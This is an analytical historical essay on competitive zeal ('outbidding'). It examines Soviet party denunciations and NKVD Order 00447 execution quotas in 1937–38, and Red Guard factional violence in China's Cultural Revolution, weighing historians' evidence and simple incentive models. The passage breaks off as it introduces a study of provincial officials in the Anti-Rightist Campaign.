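Local leaders at this stage depended on their colleagues and had little wish to lose them, so they did not compete to be the strictest. *The Great Terror*, a chapter of Jansen and Petrov's 2002 biography of the NKVD chief Nikolai Ezhov, reports that local party leaders passively resisted a check of members' credentials in 1935. Factory committees were slow too. Higher officials thought them too restrained, according to *A microstudy of Soviet mass terror* (Baltic Worlds, 2012), a review of a book by the historian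 Wendy Goldman. The pressure to denounce therefore came from superiors before it came from colleagues.

### How silence became evidence

Goldman studied five Moscow factories through word-for-word records of their party meetings. Members had to tell their party cell if the police arrested a relative, friend, boss or employee, as she explains in Rorotoko's *Inventing the Enemy* (2011). Reporting an arrest meant admitting a tie to an enemy, and concealing one was itself an offence. Aleksandr Somov headed the party committee at the Hammer and Sickle factory and had a faultless working-class background, but the party expelled him because he had been close to a young Polish communist whom the NKVD arrested.

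Managers faced the same reasoning when machinery failed. They could not blame a design flaw or a late delivery, because the party assumed that somebody had caused the damage and that somebody else had failed to report him.

Each arrest therefore put the arrested man's colleagues in danger. They could be accused of missing an enemy or protecting him, and only a colleague who had already denounced him had a good answer. Suppose denouncing a colleague carries a burden of 2, and keeping quiet about a man the NKVD later arrests carries a penalty of 20. A member who thinks his colleague has a 5 percent chance of arrest expects to lose 1 by keeping quiet, so he says nothing. At 15 percent he expects to lose 3, so he denounces him. The denunciation makes the arrest of the colleague and his friends more likely, which gives other members the same reason to denounce them. Denunciations can spread this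 way even if nobody is ambitious or believes the charges.

At Dinamo, a machine plant with 10,000 employees, one in ten party members went to prison in 1937, and the plant had three directors in six months. Its daily newspaper criticised suspect managers by name, while the security police collected secret denunciations.

Goldman found that large factory meetings, where the most aggressive speakers dominated, often voted for harsher punishments than the party committees had. We would expect this if members were performing for an audience. *Soviet History During the Great Terror* reports that party officials staged some gatherings, such as a mass meeting on Red Square, by choosing the speakers, helping to write the speeches and drafting the resolutions in advance. But staging can't easily explain why a factory meeting went further than its own committee.

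Some denouncers were insecure themselves, which is stronger evidence of outbidding. Goldman writes in Rorotoko that several ardent denouncers were hiding the arrest of family members, and that such experiences often made people more rabid in public. Outbidding should produce this pattern, since it makes the members with the weakest standing the harshest. But several cases in five factories cannot establish how common the pattern was, and secure members may have denounced people just as fiercely.

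In the interview *Five Questions for Wendy Goldman, Author of Inventing the Enemy* (Cambridge University Press, 2011), Goldman describes a factory manager who secretly denounced several coworkers while sending food and money to his own arrested relatives. This may have been false enforcement, though he could also have believed that his coworkers were guilty and his relatives innocent. Goldman thinks that people often had faith in the state and feared it at the same time.

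As the party condemned more people, each new denunciation became less credible, much as flattery lost its value in Rome. Excessive zeal began to look like an attempt to hide something. Near the end of the terror, the authorities sent some of the most ardent denouncers to the camps as "bawlers", people who had denounced the innocent.

### Postyshev in Kuibyshev

Pavel Postyshev's career shows how quickly the safe position could change. He was a candidate member of the Politburo, the party's highest decision-making body, and one of the leaders of Soviet Ukraine. At a Central Committee meeting in February and March 1937, his colleagues criticised him for publicly questioning the accusations against party members he knew. He admitted his guilt, lost his Ukrainian posts and became party chief of Kuibyshev province on the Volga.

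There he did the opposite of what had got him into trouble. Jansen and Petrov report in the later chapter *Apogee* that within three months he disbanded thirty district committees and declared their leaders enemies of the people. Georgy Malenkov, who supervised party appointments, told Stalin that this was politically damaging.

Postyshev's case is a good example of outbidding because his behaviour changed after his standing did. He was also partly obeying the leadership, which had just shown him that it wanted more vigilance. But it had not asked him to disband thirty committees, and in January 1938, less than a year after faulting him as too soft, the same leaders attacked him as too harsh for doing so. Ezhov himself joined in. The Central Committee expelled Postyshev on Stalin's proposal, and the police arrested him in February.

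At the January meeting, Malenkov reported that the party had expelled about 100,000 members in 1937 and that 65,000 appeals were still unanswered. On 18 January the Central Committee passed a general resolution against careerists who were "striving to become prominent and to be promoted by recommending expulsions from the Party". It also accused them of expelling people indiscriminately to protect themselves against charges of inadequate vigilance.

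This is almost a definition of outbidding. It includes both the ambition that Gueniffey sees in the Jacobins and the fear that Linton sees in them. But the Central Committee was not a neutral source, because its leaders had spent a year threatening people who lacked vigilance and now blamed subordinates for taking the threats seriously. Malenkov's remedy for false accusations was to unmask another kind of enemy, since he called the careerists disguised enemies who hid their hostility behind "shouts about vigilance".

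The resolution reduced the number of expulsions. The party expelled some 37,000 people in the first seven months of 1938, and over the whole year it readmitted 77,000, up from 46,000 in 1937. Arrests of communists, however, rose from about 55,000 in 1937 to about 61,000 in 1938. The leadership had restrained members who used expulsion to compete with one another, but the police, under central supervision, continued to arrest communists.

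### Order 00447

Party members made up less than a tenth of the people arrested for political crimes in those two years. Most victims died or went to the camps in "mass operations" against the wider population, the largest of which began with NKVD Order No. 00447.

On 2 July 1937 the Politburo told regional party and police chiefs to register former kulaks and criminals who had returned home after serving their sentences. Kulaks were peasants whom the state considered rich, and it had deported many of them during the collectivisation of farming. The chiefs had five days to report how many of those registered they proposed to shoot and how many to exile or imprison. Ezhov signed the order on 30 July, and the Politburo approved it the next day.

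*NKVD Order No. 00447 (English Translation)* (Orton, 2023) reproduces most of the order's text. Besides kulaks and criminals, the order targeted members of rival parties, former tsarist officials, veterans of the White armies and active believers. The police were to divide these people into two categories, shooting the "most active" and sending the rest to camps or prisons for eight to ten years.

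A three-man panel called a troika passed the sentences. It usually consisted of the regional NKVD chief, the party secretary and the prosecutor. The accused did not appear before it, had no defender and could not appeal, as Gregory explains in another chapter, *The Great Terror*. The Leningrad panel sentenced 658 people to death on 9 October 1937 alone. A police officer from Tiumen, in Siberia, later said he had sometimes presented fifty or sixty cases to his panel in an hour.

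Each region received a limit for each category. Local police chiefs could lower these figures themselves and move people from one category to the other, but they could not raise the figures without permission. A chief who wanted a higher limit had to send Ezhov a request with reasons. On paper, then, the limits were ceilings, and Moscow had set some of them below what the regions had proposed. Ezhov (1937), in *Operational Order*, gave Moscow province lower figures than its party chief, Nikita Khrushchev, had reported three weeks earlier. The reduction for Western Siberia was larger still:

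| Region | Death: reported in early July | Death: limit in the order | Camp or prison: reported in early July | Camp or prison: limit in the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow province | 8,500 | 5,000 | 32,805 | 30,000 |
| Western Siberia | 10,924 | 5,000 | 15,036 | 12,000 |

The operation was to begin on 5 August and take four months, but it took more than fifteen. By the end, the panels had sentenced nearly three times as many people as the first limits allowed:

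| Sentence | Limits of July 1937 | People sentenced by November 1938 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 75,950 | 386,798 | 5.1 times |
| Camp or prison | 193,000 | 380,599 | 2.0 times |
| Total | 268,950 | 767,397 | 2.9 times |

The starting totals exactly match the sum of the figures for each republic and for the labour camps in The Dmitriev Affair's *Yezhov's initial quotas for 1st and 2nd category arrests, July 1937*. The final totals come from the document that Ezhov signed when he handed over the NKVD in December 1938. They run only to 1 November, so they slightly understate the outcome. The number sent to camps or prisons is the total minus the death sentences. Gregory attributes 681,000 executions to this order, but that is roughly the number of death sentences in all the political cases of 1937 and 1938.

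The sentences also became harsher. The July limits provided for executing 28 percent of the people sentenced, but the panels condemned 50 percent to death. If officials had merely found more suspects than expected, both categories should have grown at a similar rate, unless the additional suspects were more dangerous. That is unlikely, because Ezhov had ordered the police to deal with the most dangerous people first.

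### The requests for higher limits

Ezhov encouraged officials to exceed the ceilings he had set. In October 1937 he told the new NKVD chief in Smolensk that he could have any limits he needed, and that it was "better too far than not far enough". According to Gregory, regional leaders concluded that failing to ask for more would look like bureaucratic inertia, or even the act of an enemy.

In mid-July, Ezhov discussed the limits with regional NKVD heads at a conference in Moscow, and two police chiefs later described the pressure there. Sergei Mironov of Western Siberia testified that Ezhov threatened those who showed "operational inertness", that several were arrested within days, and that the others left depressed. Aleksandr Uspenskii of Orenburg remembered the regional heads trying to outdo one another with gigantic figures.

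The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, since officials could be both frightened and competitive. But both come from prisoners interrogated in 1939, after Ezhov had fallen from power, when it was useful to blame him. Jansen and Petrov checked Mironov's story against personnel records and found that two of the chiefs Ezhov had supposedly threatened were promoted that autumn. Other regional chiefs did lose their posts or their freedom that month, so the threat was real.

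Omsk, in Siberia, had one of the steepest increases in its execution limit. Its NKVD chief, E. P. Salyn', was said to have protested against the limits, and he lost his post on 23 July. The order allowed his successor 1,000 executions. Stalin agreed to raise this to 8,000, and by 10 December the Omsk panel had sentenced 11,050 people to death. A third chief, Valukhin, then asked Ezhov to approve the last fifty death sentences, which exceeded the latest limit.

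Valukhin's message shows why the requests are hard to classify. Omsk had gone to eleven times its original limit, which no order had demanded in advance, yet he was anxious to get permission for the last fifty names. He wanted his superiors to see him as both vigilant and obedient. He received a decoration the following month.

The timing of a request from the Gorky region, east of Moscow, makes it better evidence of outbidding. On 31 January 1938 the Politburo raised the limits for twenty-two regions and republics and extended the work of their panels. Gorky was not on the list, which appears in Bukovsky Archive's *Dealing with "Anti-Soviet Elements"*, so its panel had to finish by 15 February.

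Four days later the Gorky party secretary, Yuly Kaganovich, telegraphed Stalin that the panel had completed its work and sentenced 9,600 people, and that the region had up to 9,000 "kulak anti-Soviet elements" on its register. His committee "requests additional quotas of 3,000 for 1st category arrests", meaning executions, in the translation in Bukovsky Archive's *Great Terror in Gorky Region*. He also asked for 2,000 more camp sentences and an extension to 20 March.

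Kaganovich asked for more on his own initiative, since Moscow had just told Gorky to finish. He may have believed in the danger he described, or he may have noticed that other regions had received more and assumed that his should too. His position was not obviously insecure, since his brother Lazar was one of Stalin's closest associates. The telegram shows that a regional leader volunteered to kill more people than Moscow had assigned him, but his reason remains uncertain.

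Competition also spread down the hierarchy. One police officer in Western Siberia recalled that the mood "reached ecstasy" when officers there heard that their province ranked second in the country for liquidating enemies in 1937. After a conference in January 1938, the head of the NKVD in Tula told his staff that their province was lagging behind and made their departments compete over arrests. One participant later testified that Ezhov had praised the chiefs at that conference who cited "astronomic" numbers, such as 70,000 arrests in the Far East. These officers were trying to outdo one another in front of a superior who compared their numbers. Chinese provincial officials would also face this incentive.

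### Stalin's plan or the regions' initiative

Historians disagree about whether this competition drove the terror or was merely the means of carrying it out. J. Arch Getty's *Origins of the Great Purges* (1985) challenged the view that one man could have been solely responsible, and drew attention to provincial party officials. In later work, Getty stressed how much these officials feared the elections due in December 1937. A new constitution had restored the vote to former kulaks and priests and provided for secret ballots with several candidates.

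Some of the evidence supports him. At the June 1937 meeting of the Central Committee, the head of the Kazakh government warned that mullahs, Trotskyists and other enemies were already preparing for the elections. The July estimates from Moscow and Western Siberia were higher than the limits in the order, so at first the centre was holding these regions back. The four months allotted to the operation would also have ended just before the vote.

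But fear of the elections cannot explain why the operation continued after October 1937, when the leadership abolished contested elections and so removed the danger that local leaders had complained about. The Politburo kept raising the limits until August 1938, eight months after the vote.

Oleg Khlevniuk, a historian of the Soviet leadership, thinks it was Stalin. He calls the terror "a purposeful operation, planned on a state scale", and regards local initiative as part of the plan. Jansen and Petrov agree, pointing out that Stalin started the process by asking the regions for numbers, so the July estimates were replies to his request. He personally approved the increase for Omsk, and he and Vyacheslav Molotov, the head of the government, allotted Krasnoiarsk province another 6,600 executions.

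The records only partly support this view. The Politburo formally approved 183,750 additional sentences. Ezhov approved about 300,000 more without a formal decision, always after a regional request. Jansen and Petrov think he was following Stalin's notes or spoken instructions. This is plausible, but they could not confirm it because Stalin's papers in the Presidential Archive were closed to them. The largest single increase depended on more than competition between regions. On 31 January 1938, the Politburo added 57,200 people, 48,000 of them for execution, after the central NKVD had drawn up a proposal covering all twenty-two regions. Thirteen days earlier, the Central Committee had condemned careerists inside the party.

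That sequence suggests the party purge and the mass operations had different causes. Goldman, who worked from factory records, argues that the system was close to getting out of control. Khlevniuk, who worked from Politburo files, found that Stalin never relaxed his control over regional bosses. Both can be right, because a party secretary who couldn't predict whom his next meeting would expel might still wait for Moscow's permission before exceeding a limit. The argument was still going on when *Top Down vs. Bottom-up* (2015) objected to parts of a new collection of research on the terror.

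The factory denunciations and Postyshev's sudden severity look most like outbidding, because people went beyond their instructions when their own loyalty was in doubt. The executions under Order 00447 look more like obedience, since Jansen and Petrov find that most regions kept strictly within the limits they had at the time. The requests for higher limits combine the two, because officials competed by asking for more but needed Moscow's approval before acting on them.

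Moscow could also punish excess. Bulakh, the NKVD chief in Ordzhonikidze province in the North Caucasus, started his operation a week early and later exceeded his limit. In January 1938 Ezhov criticised him for inventing conspiracies but called him an excellent executive. Two months later Bulakh lost his job for exceeding the limit, and in April the police arrested him. An ambitious chief therefore had reason to ask Moscow for a higher limit and to wait for an answer before exceeding the current one.

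From the summer of 1937, the police arrested Poles, Germans and other national minorities as potential spies. These operations had no regional limits, so local chiefs could arrest as many people as they wanted. Of the roughly 335,500 people sentenced, 74 percent received the death penalty, compared with 50 percent under Order 00447, which set regional limits. The limits may have restrained the panels, but Stalin also regarded these minorities as a particular danger, and Moscow itself confirmed most of the sentences. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of competition among officials from that of the severity of the original orders.

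### What the end of the operation shows

In mid-November 1938, Moscow stopped the mass operations and the panels stopped work. Ezhov lost control of the NKVD that month and was executed in February 1940. Regional officials who had been asking for higher limits since the previous summer did not continue the killing on their own.

The terror had some features of a runaway purity spiral, but Stalin could stop it. Officials were competing for their superiors' approval, and once large numbers of arrests no longer earned it, they had no reason to offer more. This is strong evidence that the competition depended on approval from above, but weaker evidence that Stalin intended the result from the beginning. He could have meant the original limits seriously, then found officials' requests for higher limits useful and kept granting them until the damage became too great.

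By then, production had suffered at Dinamo and other factories because inexperienced people had replaced arrested managers, and workers were spending their time in meetings. The purges had also weakened the country's defences. Even so, the historians Bordyugov and Junge, whose book Eesti.ca discusses, conclude that the question of why Stalin cancelled the order "remains open".

The timing also suggests that danger does not fully explain the terror. Stalin had expected war since 1937 and wanted to destroy a possible "fifth column" of people who might help an invader from inside the country. Molotov still defended the terror on these grounds decades later. But war was closer in November 1938 than in July 1937, so a policy driven only by fear of invasion should have continued. Stalin may have decided that he had removed the danger at home, or that he could not prepare for war while his officials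 were destroying one another. Either way, the decision was his. On 31 December, six weeks after the panels had stopped, he approved in pencil a request from Krasnoiarsk for more executions.

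## The Red Guards: rival groups claiming the same leader

Chinese high-school students were competing to look devoted to the revolution well before the Cultural Revolution began. Universities judged applicants on exam results, family background and "political activism", which in practice meant having joined the Communist Youth League, the party's youth organisation. Unger describes this competition in *Turmoil at the Grassroots in China's Cultural Revolution*, drawing on interviews that he and his colleague Anita Chan began in the 1970s with people who had left China for Hong Kong.

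Classmates could prepare for the exam together because it was nationwide, and nobody could change the family he was born into. League places were scarcer, because each class could admit only a few members a year, and in the senior grades the existing members largely chose them. Ambitious students courted the members in their class and tried to look more devoted than the other nonmembers. Some filled diaries with revolutionary feeling and left them open for others to read.

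A doubter can write such a diary as easily as a believer, so it proves very little. The students seem to have known this, since many told Unger that these efforts, including their own, had embarrassed them and that they had longed to prove their devotion in a grander way. Unger cites a 1982 study by the political scientist Susan Shirk, who called a system that rewards political virtue with careers a "virtuocracy". The contest fits the definition of outbidding well, but before 1966 it produced hypocrisy rather than violence.

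### Family labels and the first Red Guards

Students competed on unequal terms because every family had an official class label, which depended on the father's occupation before the Communists took power and which children inherited. Revolutionary officials and soldiers, industrial workers and poor peasants were "red". Professionals, clerks, peddlers and peasants who had owned their land had a middling label. Former landlords and capitalists, and people the party had punished, had a bad one.

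A display of devotion counted for less if it came from a student with the wrong label. At an elite school, when children of educated families showed devotion, red classmates often scoffed that such people had no reason to be grateful to the party. In the mid-1960s the League gave more preference to red applicants, which worried middling students, but in 1965 it improved middling students' chances again, which angered the red ones.

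Red students were the first to turn violent, even though students with middling and bad labels were less secure, so insecurity alone doesn't explain why people became harsh. Mao's campaign began with attacks on "bourgeois" authorities, and red students used it to beat teachers from bad-class families and to attack principals who had put academic results first. They called themselves Red Guards and kept out anyone without a red label. In the autumn, Mao turned the campaign against party leaders. Students with middling labels then formed their own Red Guard groups and attacked local officials, many of whom were their red classmates' parents.

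In the mid-1970s, Unger, Chan and Stanley Rosen asked 74 former high-school students from the southern city of Guangzhou which side each of their classmates had taken, which gave them data on about 2,200 people. Among the officials' children, 73 percent had joined the Loyalists, who defended the local party, and only 8 percent had stayed out of the conflict. Among students with middling class labels from educated families, 61 percent had joined the Rebels. Red working-class students split, with 40 percent Loyalist and 34 percent Rebel. Most students with bad labels stayed at home.

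The bad-class students had the most to prove, so their absence is hard to explain by outbidding. Unger thinks many of them knew they would suffer for taking part, whereas a red label gave students some protection if their side lost. Suppose victory is worth 10 to any student and each side has an even chance. If defeat is worth −4 to a red student, he gains 3 on average by joining. If it is worth −30 to a bad-class student, he loses 10 on average, so he stays at home however much he wants to prove himself. Shaky standing may lead people to outbid their rivals, but they have little reason to try if they expect punishment whatever they do.

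The survey relies on memories up to ten years old, and people who emigrated may not have known both sides equally well. But the respondents had spent years in class with the people they described, and fought beside some of them and against others.

### When restraint became suspect

After Mao withdrew the party's work teams at the end of July 1966, his approval mattered more to a student group than its classmates' opinion, and he seldom said exactly what would win it. ChinaFile's *How Reds Smashed Reds*, a review of a book by the sociologist Andrew Walder, describes how Mao's wife, Jiang Qing, told high school Red Guards that the leaders were not recommending beatings, but that "beating people is no big deal". Within weeks Mao dismissed a report of disorder in the capital by saying that "Beijing is too civilized". He had not told anybody to beat a teacher and could later claim that people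 had misunderstood him, but anyone who called for restraint was now asking for less than he seemed to want.

The review also quotes a memoir by the writer Jung Chang, who remembered a seventeen-year-old in Sichuan lecturing classmates for holding back from attacks on teachers. He quoted Mao's saying that mercy to the enemy is cruelty to the people, and told them not to be Red Guards if they were afraid of blood. Chang wrote that his behavior could only inspire revulsion, but the others fell silent because they could not argue with him. Her account fits preference falsification, although she could only guess what her classmates felt, and she admitted that she was keen to become a Red Guard.

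The violence in Beijing was worst in August. At least eight high-school party secretaries, principals and vice-principals were murdered or killed themselves that month, and many more teachers died.

In early August, Red Guards from three Beijing high schools publicly appealed against indiscriminate beatings. Mao had just written to one of these groups to support it, so rivals could not easily dismiss its members as conservatives. But he did not take up their appeal. He made his remark about Beijing later that month, and the authorities ordered the police and the army not to interfere with the students. In December, Red Guards from the capital's elite high schools, who had founded the movement, formed the United Action Committee. It openly criticised the Central Cultural Revolution Group, which spoke for Mao. Their role as founders did not protect them from the police, who arrested many of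 the committee's members in January 1967. Mao had them released in April.

### Yang: violence as proof

In *The Red Guard Generation and Political Activism in China*, Yang (2016) argues that the Red Guards were acting out an imaginary revolution. They had grown up with a political mythology that encouraged violence as proof of revolutionary credentials. They had competed for places in the Youth League, whereas their elders had fought the Japanese and won a civil war.

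*The Red Guard Generation Revisited* (Wasserstrom, 2017), a favourable review, lists examples of the imitation that Yang describes. The young people who fought street battles in Chongqing had watched films about guerrilla warfare against the Japanese. Red Guards retraced the journeys of earlier revolutionaries, struck poses from revolutionary operas and denounced Chinese opponents in language their predecessors had used for foreign enemies. In a passage that Dawn quotes, Yang writes that the young rebels were "performing in a revolutionary drama", but adds that performance and reality were one.

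A student who feared that he was a hypocrite could therefore perform to convince himself, whereas the doubters in the wine experiment were pretending. Unger's interviewees similarly described wanting, after years of trivial displays, to prove their sincerity to themselves as well as to others.

The two main forms of Red Guard violence differed considerably in how well they signaled commitment. Beating a teacher who could not hit back took little courage, so uncommitted students could do it almost as easily as committed ones. Commitment was much harder to fake when fighting an armed rival group, because students could be killed. If students wanted to prove themselves, we would expect them to move on to more dangerous opponents once beatings had become common. They did so between 1966 and 1967, but by then Mao had also changed the targets and both sides had weapons.

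Yang's account explains why students were willing to fight better than it explains why they fought one another, because both sides had seen the same films and wanted to be worthy of the same heroes. Chongqing is also unusual to generalise from, because many of the fighters there were arms-industry workers, who had not come straight from the competition in the schools.

### Walder: a choice that became dangerous to lose

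In *Ambiguity and Choice in Political Movements*, Walder (2006) asks why students who all swore loyalty to Mao split into factions. Like Unger, he had once thought that privileged students defended the existing order and less privileged ones attacked it. He changed his mind after using wall posters, pamphlets, captured files and later histories to reconstruct events at 22 Beijing universities, which had 71 percent of the city's university students.

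The work teams consistently tried to protect university leaders at only two of the 22 universities. At thirteen they ended up destroying the leadership, and at the other seven they protected some officials and purged the rest. This contradicts the older explanation, which depends on the assumption that the teams tried to protect leaders, so that students could see which side served their interests. The team at Beijing University judged 694 officials and classed two thirds of them as guilty of severe errors or crimes against the party. It had already demolished the existing order, so students there could not defend it.

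A student who had been close to the fallen leaders now had to show his loyalty, and he had two sensible ways to do it. He could obey the work team, which claimed to represent Mao, or he could denounce his former patrons in the most violent terms. The second choice, which looks like outbidding, often brought him into conflict with the team, because many teams tried to stop students from beating and imprisoning people. Students with the same background chose differently because nobody could tell which choice Mao would reward.

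Walder's best evidence is the background of the students and staff whom the teams punished for opposing them. At the Foreign Languages Institute, two thirds of the 892 people attacked came from red families, and more than 80 percent belonged to the party or the Youth League. Of the 66 people who lost leadership posts at the Geology Institute, 80 percent came from red families and 88 percent were party or League members. The best-known rebel leaders were also insiders. Kuai Dafu of Qinghua University was a class officer whose parents were both poor peasants and party members. Tan Houlan of Beijing Normal University was a party member whom the party had sent back to study.

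Several of these figures may be unreliable because they come from pamphlets and newspapers that the opponents' own side published, and its writers had good reason to stress how red they were. Walder also gives no matching figures for the students who supported the teams, so we cannot tell whether insiders were more likely than others to resist. But his argument requires only that many privileged students were on each side, and the evidence for that is strong.

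When the work teams left, their supporters stayed in control of the universities and became known as the "majority" faction. The teams had put political charges in the files of their opponents, the "minority", and these charges could ruin their careers. Minority students went to the government ministries that had sent the teams to find the team leaders and demand apologies and the files. In several cases they occupied ministry offices for weeks.

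Walder thinks the minority occupied ministries mainly in self-defence, to erase the charges against its members, though historians long took this for radicalism. The majority had no charges to erase, so it didn't occupy ministries. In early October Mao's circle openly backed the minority and promised to destroy the files. The minority's attacks on the ministries suited Mao's plan to extend the purge to higher officials. In *Rebellion and Repression in China, 1966-1969*, Walder (2017) dates the rebels' growing strength from this support. The majority collapsed and was left with a reputation for conservatism, though its members had done little to earn it.

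The winners split in turn when they tried to seize power in early 1967. In a Rorotoko interview about *Fractured Rebellion*, Walder describes the students as trapped. A student who had taken a stand and lost could expect a ruined future at best, and prison or a labour camp at worst, so each side kept fighting to avoid defeat.

He finds a parallel in Charles Tilly's history of the revolt in the Vendée. The revolutionaries imposed an oath on priests, which split the local clergy and then forced parishioners to choose a church. Once people had chosen, Tilly writes, the hardliners in each camp "pressed for further proofs of faith" from their own side. If this is right, a purity spiral can begin after a group has divided for other reasons.

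### The armed factions of 1967 and 1968

Rebels across China divided in much the same way in 1967, when the movement had grown to include workers and officials as well as students. Walder and Chu (2020), in *Generating a Violent Insurgency*, studied these divisions using local histories from 2,246 cities and counties, 97 percent of the total. The histories cover about 17,000 relevant events from 1967 and 1968.

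On 22 January 1967 the leadership in Beijing called on rebels to seize power from local governments. Within nine days rebels had overthrown almost half of these governments. The coalitions that did so never included every local rebel group, and those left out typically called the seizure a sham with conservative aims. The winners made similar accusations in return. Mao then ordered the army to support the left, so each commander had to decide which rebels counted as the left. From then on, the groups that commanders recognised defended the army, while those they rejected opposed it.

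Walder and Chu found that factions formed fastest where rebels had seized power and soldiers had then stepped in, as we would expect if this account is right. Factions formed about 1.5 times as fast in places where both events had happened by the end of March as in places where neither had, and 1.3 times as fast where there was only a seizure of power. Military intervention by itself made no clear difference. Factions eventually appeared in 88 percent of the places with both events and 60 percent of those with neither. The comparison adjusts for population and whether a place was urban, but places where rebels seized power early may also have already had more determined rebels.

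Messages from Beijing quickly raised or lowered the level of fighting. In April 1967 the leadership forbade the army to use force against rebels. In July it purged a commander in central China who had continued to repress them, and radicals in the capital urged rebels elsewhere to "drag out" others like him. Clashes peaked in August. Mao then purged some of the radicals and ordered rebels to return their weapons, and the number of clashes fell sharply.

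The clashes that remained were much deadlier. From July to September 1967 there were 2,050 recorded rebel actions and 4,207 deaths, or about 2 deaths per action. From May to July 1968 there were only 967 actions but 7,690 deaths, or about 8 per action. The histories give a death toll for 46 percent of rebel actions in 1968, up from 25 percent in 1967, which Walder and Chu take as a sign that deaths had become more common. Among actions with a death toll, the average roughly doubled between the same two periods, from 7.9 to 16.3.

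Walder and Chu attribute this to the rising danger of defeat. By 1968 it was clear that army officers would run most of the new local governments. A faction that had fought those officers for a year could expect them to take revenge. The table shows the average number of deaths per rebel action in places with short, medium and long conflicts.

| Typical length of conflict | Early period | Middle period | Late period |
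|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 18 months | 1.6 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| 21 months | 2.2 | 2.9 | 10.1 |

Suppose that a faction that fights on suffers 10 units of harm from the fighting and has an even chance of also suffering the harm done to losers. If losers suffer only 4 units, the faction should surrender, because fighting would bring 12 units on average. After a year of killing, losers might suffer 60 units. Fighting on would then bring 40 units on average, so it is the better choice, even though nobody has become more devoted to Mao.

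Long conflicts also gave factions time to train and find better weapons, and left their members with more deaths to avenge. Walder and Chu accept that the fighters of 1968 were better equipped, but argue that this explains how they fought, not why they were willing to risk so much. Their data cannot measure fear of losing directly, but they have some evidence that it was justified. In one county in Guangxi, in the south, 1,262 people died as the new government established itself. Two thirds had ties to the losing faction, and only four belonged to the winning one.

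### Which explanation fits which violence

Yang, Unger and Walder lead us to expect different things:

| Motive | Who should be most violent | When violence should increase | Best evidence for it | Best evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving commitment | Students who doubt their own standing or sincerity | When violence wins approval | The beatings of August 1966 | Most bad-class students stayed at home |
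| Group interest | Groups with the most to gain or lose from the existing order, on opposite sides | When that order comes under threat | The Guangzhou survey | Privileged students on both sides in Beijing |
| Fear of losing | Factions that expect punishment if they lose | The longer a conflict lasts | Rising deaths per clash by 1968 | The beatings of August 1966 |

The difference is clearest in August 1966. The teachers who died had no faction and could not take revenge, so fear of losing to them cannot explain the attacks. The attackers may have wanted to prove themselves, as Yang argues, or to settle scores with teachers who had favoured other pupils, as Unger's account suggests. The silence of Jung Chang's classmates is better evidence of pressure to join in than of a contest over who could be harshest.

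The armed conflict of 1968 fits Walder's explanation better. If young people had been fighting mainly to prove themselves, it is hard to see why they became so much deadlier after eighteen months, and mostly in places where nobody had settled the dispute. Fear of losing can also explain escalation without a rising standard of devotion, because two factions can kill more people each month while making the same claims about Mao.

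Unger and Walder disagree partly because they studied different groups. Unger accepts that students at Beijing's universities reacted to immediate political events. They already had their university places, so class labels mattered less to them than to high-school students. Elsewhere the pattern varied even within a city. At one university in Kunming, in the south-west, ordinary students attacked the leaders for favouring political activists. At another nearby, the activists attacked the leaders for not being red enough, as we would expect from outbidding.

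### Who did the killing

Walder's *Rebellion and Repression in China, 1966–1971* (2014) estimated that 1.1 to 1.6 million people died. Stanford News' *China’s Cultural Revolution was a power grab from within the government* (2019) gives his later figure of 1.6 million. The published local histories and some internal reports account for only 273,934 deaths, and the rest is a statistical estimate of what they leave out. Many of these sources describe widespread killing without giving a number, and Walder counted those deaths as zero. An earlier study, *The Cultural Revolution in the Countryside*, estimated 750,000 to 1.5 million deaths in rural China alone.

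Red Guards caused a small share of these deaths. Walder and Chu's figures for 1967 and 1968 separate the actions of rebels from those of the authorities:

| Cause | Recorded deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and officials | 118,944 | 85% |
| Armed clashes between factions | 18,036 | 13% |
| Other actions by rebels | 2,358 | 2% |

The rebels' 15 percent includes deaths that workers and other adults caused, so the students' share was smaller, though nobody has measured it separately. The table also leaves out the teachers and others whom students killed in 1966. After allowing for missing records, Walder and Chu estimate that about a quarter of a million people died in factional clashes and close to a million in military operations and the persecution campaigns that followed. On those figures, factional fighting caused about a fifth of the deaths.

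Official accounts emphasise the damage the rebels did, so the local histories are more likely to understate the authorities' share of the killings than to exaggerate it. But the categories of authorities and rebels overlap, because the new local governments, called revolutionary committees, included rebel leaders as well as officers and party officials. Some killings in the name of the state were therefore also acts of factional revenge. Even so, rivalry among students cannot directly explain most of the deaths. Whether the officials who ordered the killings were competing with one another is a separate question.

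### The army restores order

By the spring of 1968, students on Beijing campuses were fighting with spears, bricks and Molotov cocktails, and they later used snipers. The faction of Nie Yuanzi, a party official at Beijing University whose wall poster had helped start the movement, imprisoned and tortured 218 rivals. On 28 July Mao summoned the student leaders and told them that the masses would not accept civil war. He said that anyone who continued to attack the army, sabotage transport or kill people would be a bandit, and warned, "We will wipe them out."

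For two years rival groups had been able to read what they wanted into Mao's words, but this message was too clear for that. Soldiers occupied the campuses, disbanded the student organisations and detained their leaders. Nie later went to prison. Elsewhere, the authorities set up revolutionary committees and treated any rebels who resisted them as counter-revolutionaries. The share of cities and counties with a committee rose from 18 percent at the end of 1967 to more than 91 percent by November 1968.

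Factional fighting dwindled as the committees took over. In May 1968, soldiers and officials had started attacking rebels, and people with suspect family backgrounds or foreign ties, much more often, and these attacks remained frequent until early 1969.

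## Do insecure officials act more harshly? Statistical tests

If officials use harshness to prove their loyalty, the harshest should be those whose loyalty is in doubt and those with the most to gain from a superior's approval. A single career such as Postyshev's cannot establish either pattern. China in the late 1950s allows a better test because hundreds of provincial, city and county leaders carried out the same two campaigns at the same time, some much more severely than others.

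In 1956 Mao invited criticism of the Communist Party and received far more than he expected. The following June he launched the Anti-Rightist Campaign against the critics. The party labelled 552,877 people "rightists" and punished them with anything from demotion to imprisonment. In the 1980s it cleared all but 96 of them. In 1958 Mao began the Great Leap Forward to raise farm and industrial output very quickly, but it led to a famine that killed about thirty million people.

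### Distrusted leaders in the Anti-Rightist Campaign

Before 1949, some Communists fought in the Red Army while others worked undercover in Nationalist-held areas. Mao trusted the soldiers, whom he had commanded, but was suspicious of the underground agents. Each agent dealt with a single superior who might since have died, so often nobody could vouch for them. Many had also spent time in Nationalist custody and could not prove that they had betrayed no one there. In May 1949 Mao secretly instructed the party to give the agents lower-ranked jobs and gradually replace them.

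In the dissertation *Regime Consolidation, Bureaucratic Compliance, and Political Control in Modern China* (2023), Qian asks whether local leaders who had been agents were harsher in 1957 than those who had been soldiers. Qian and Steve Bai published the research as a shorter article in 2024.

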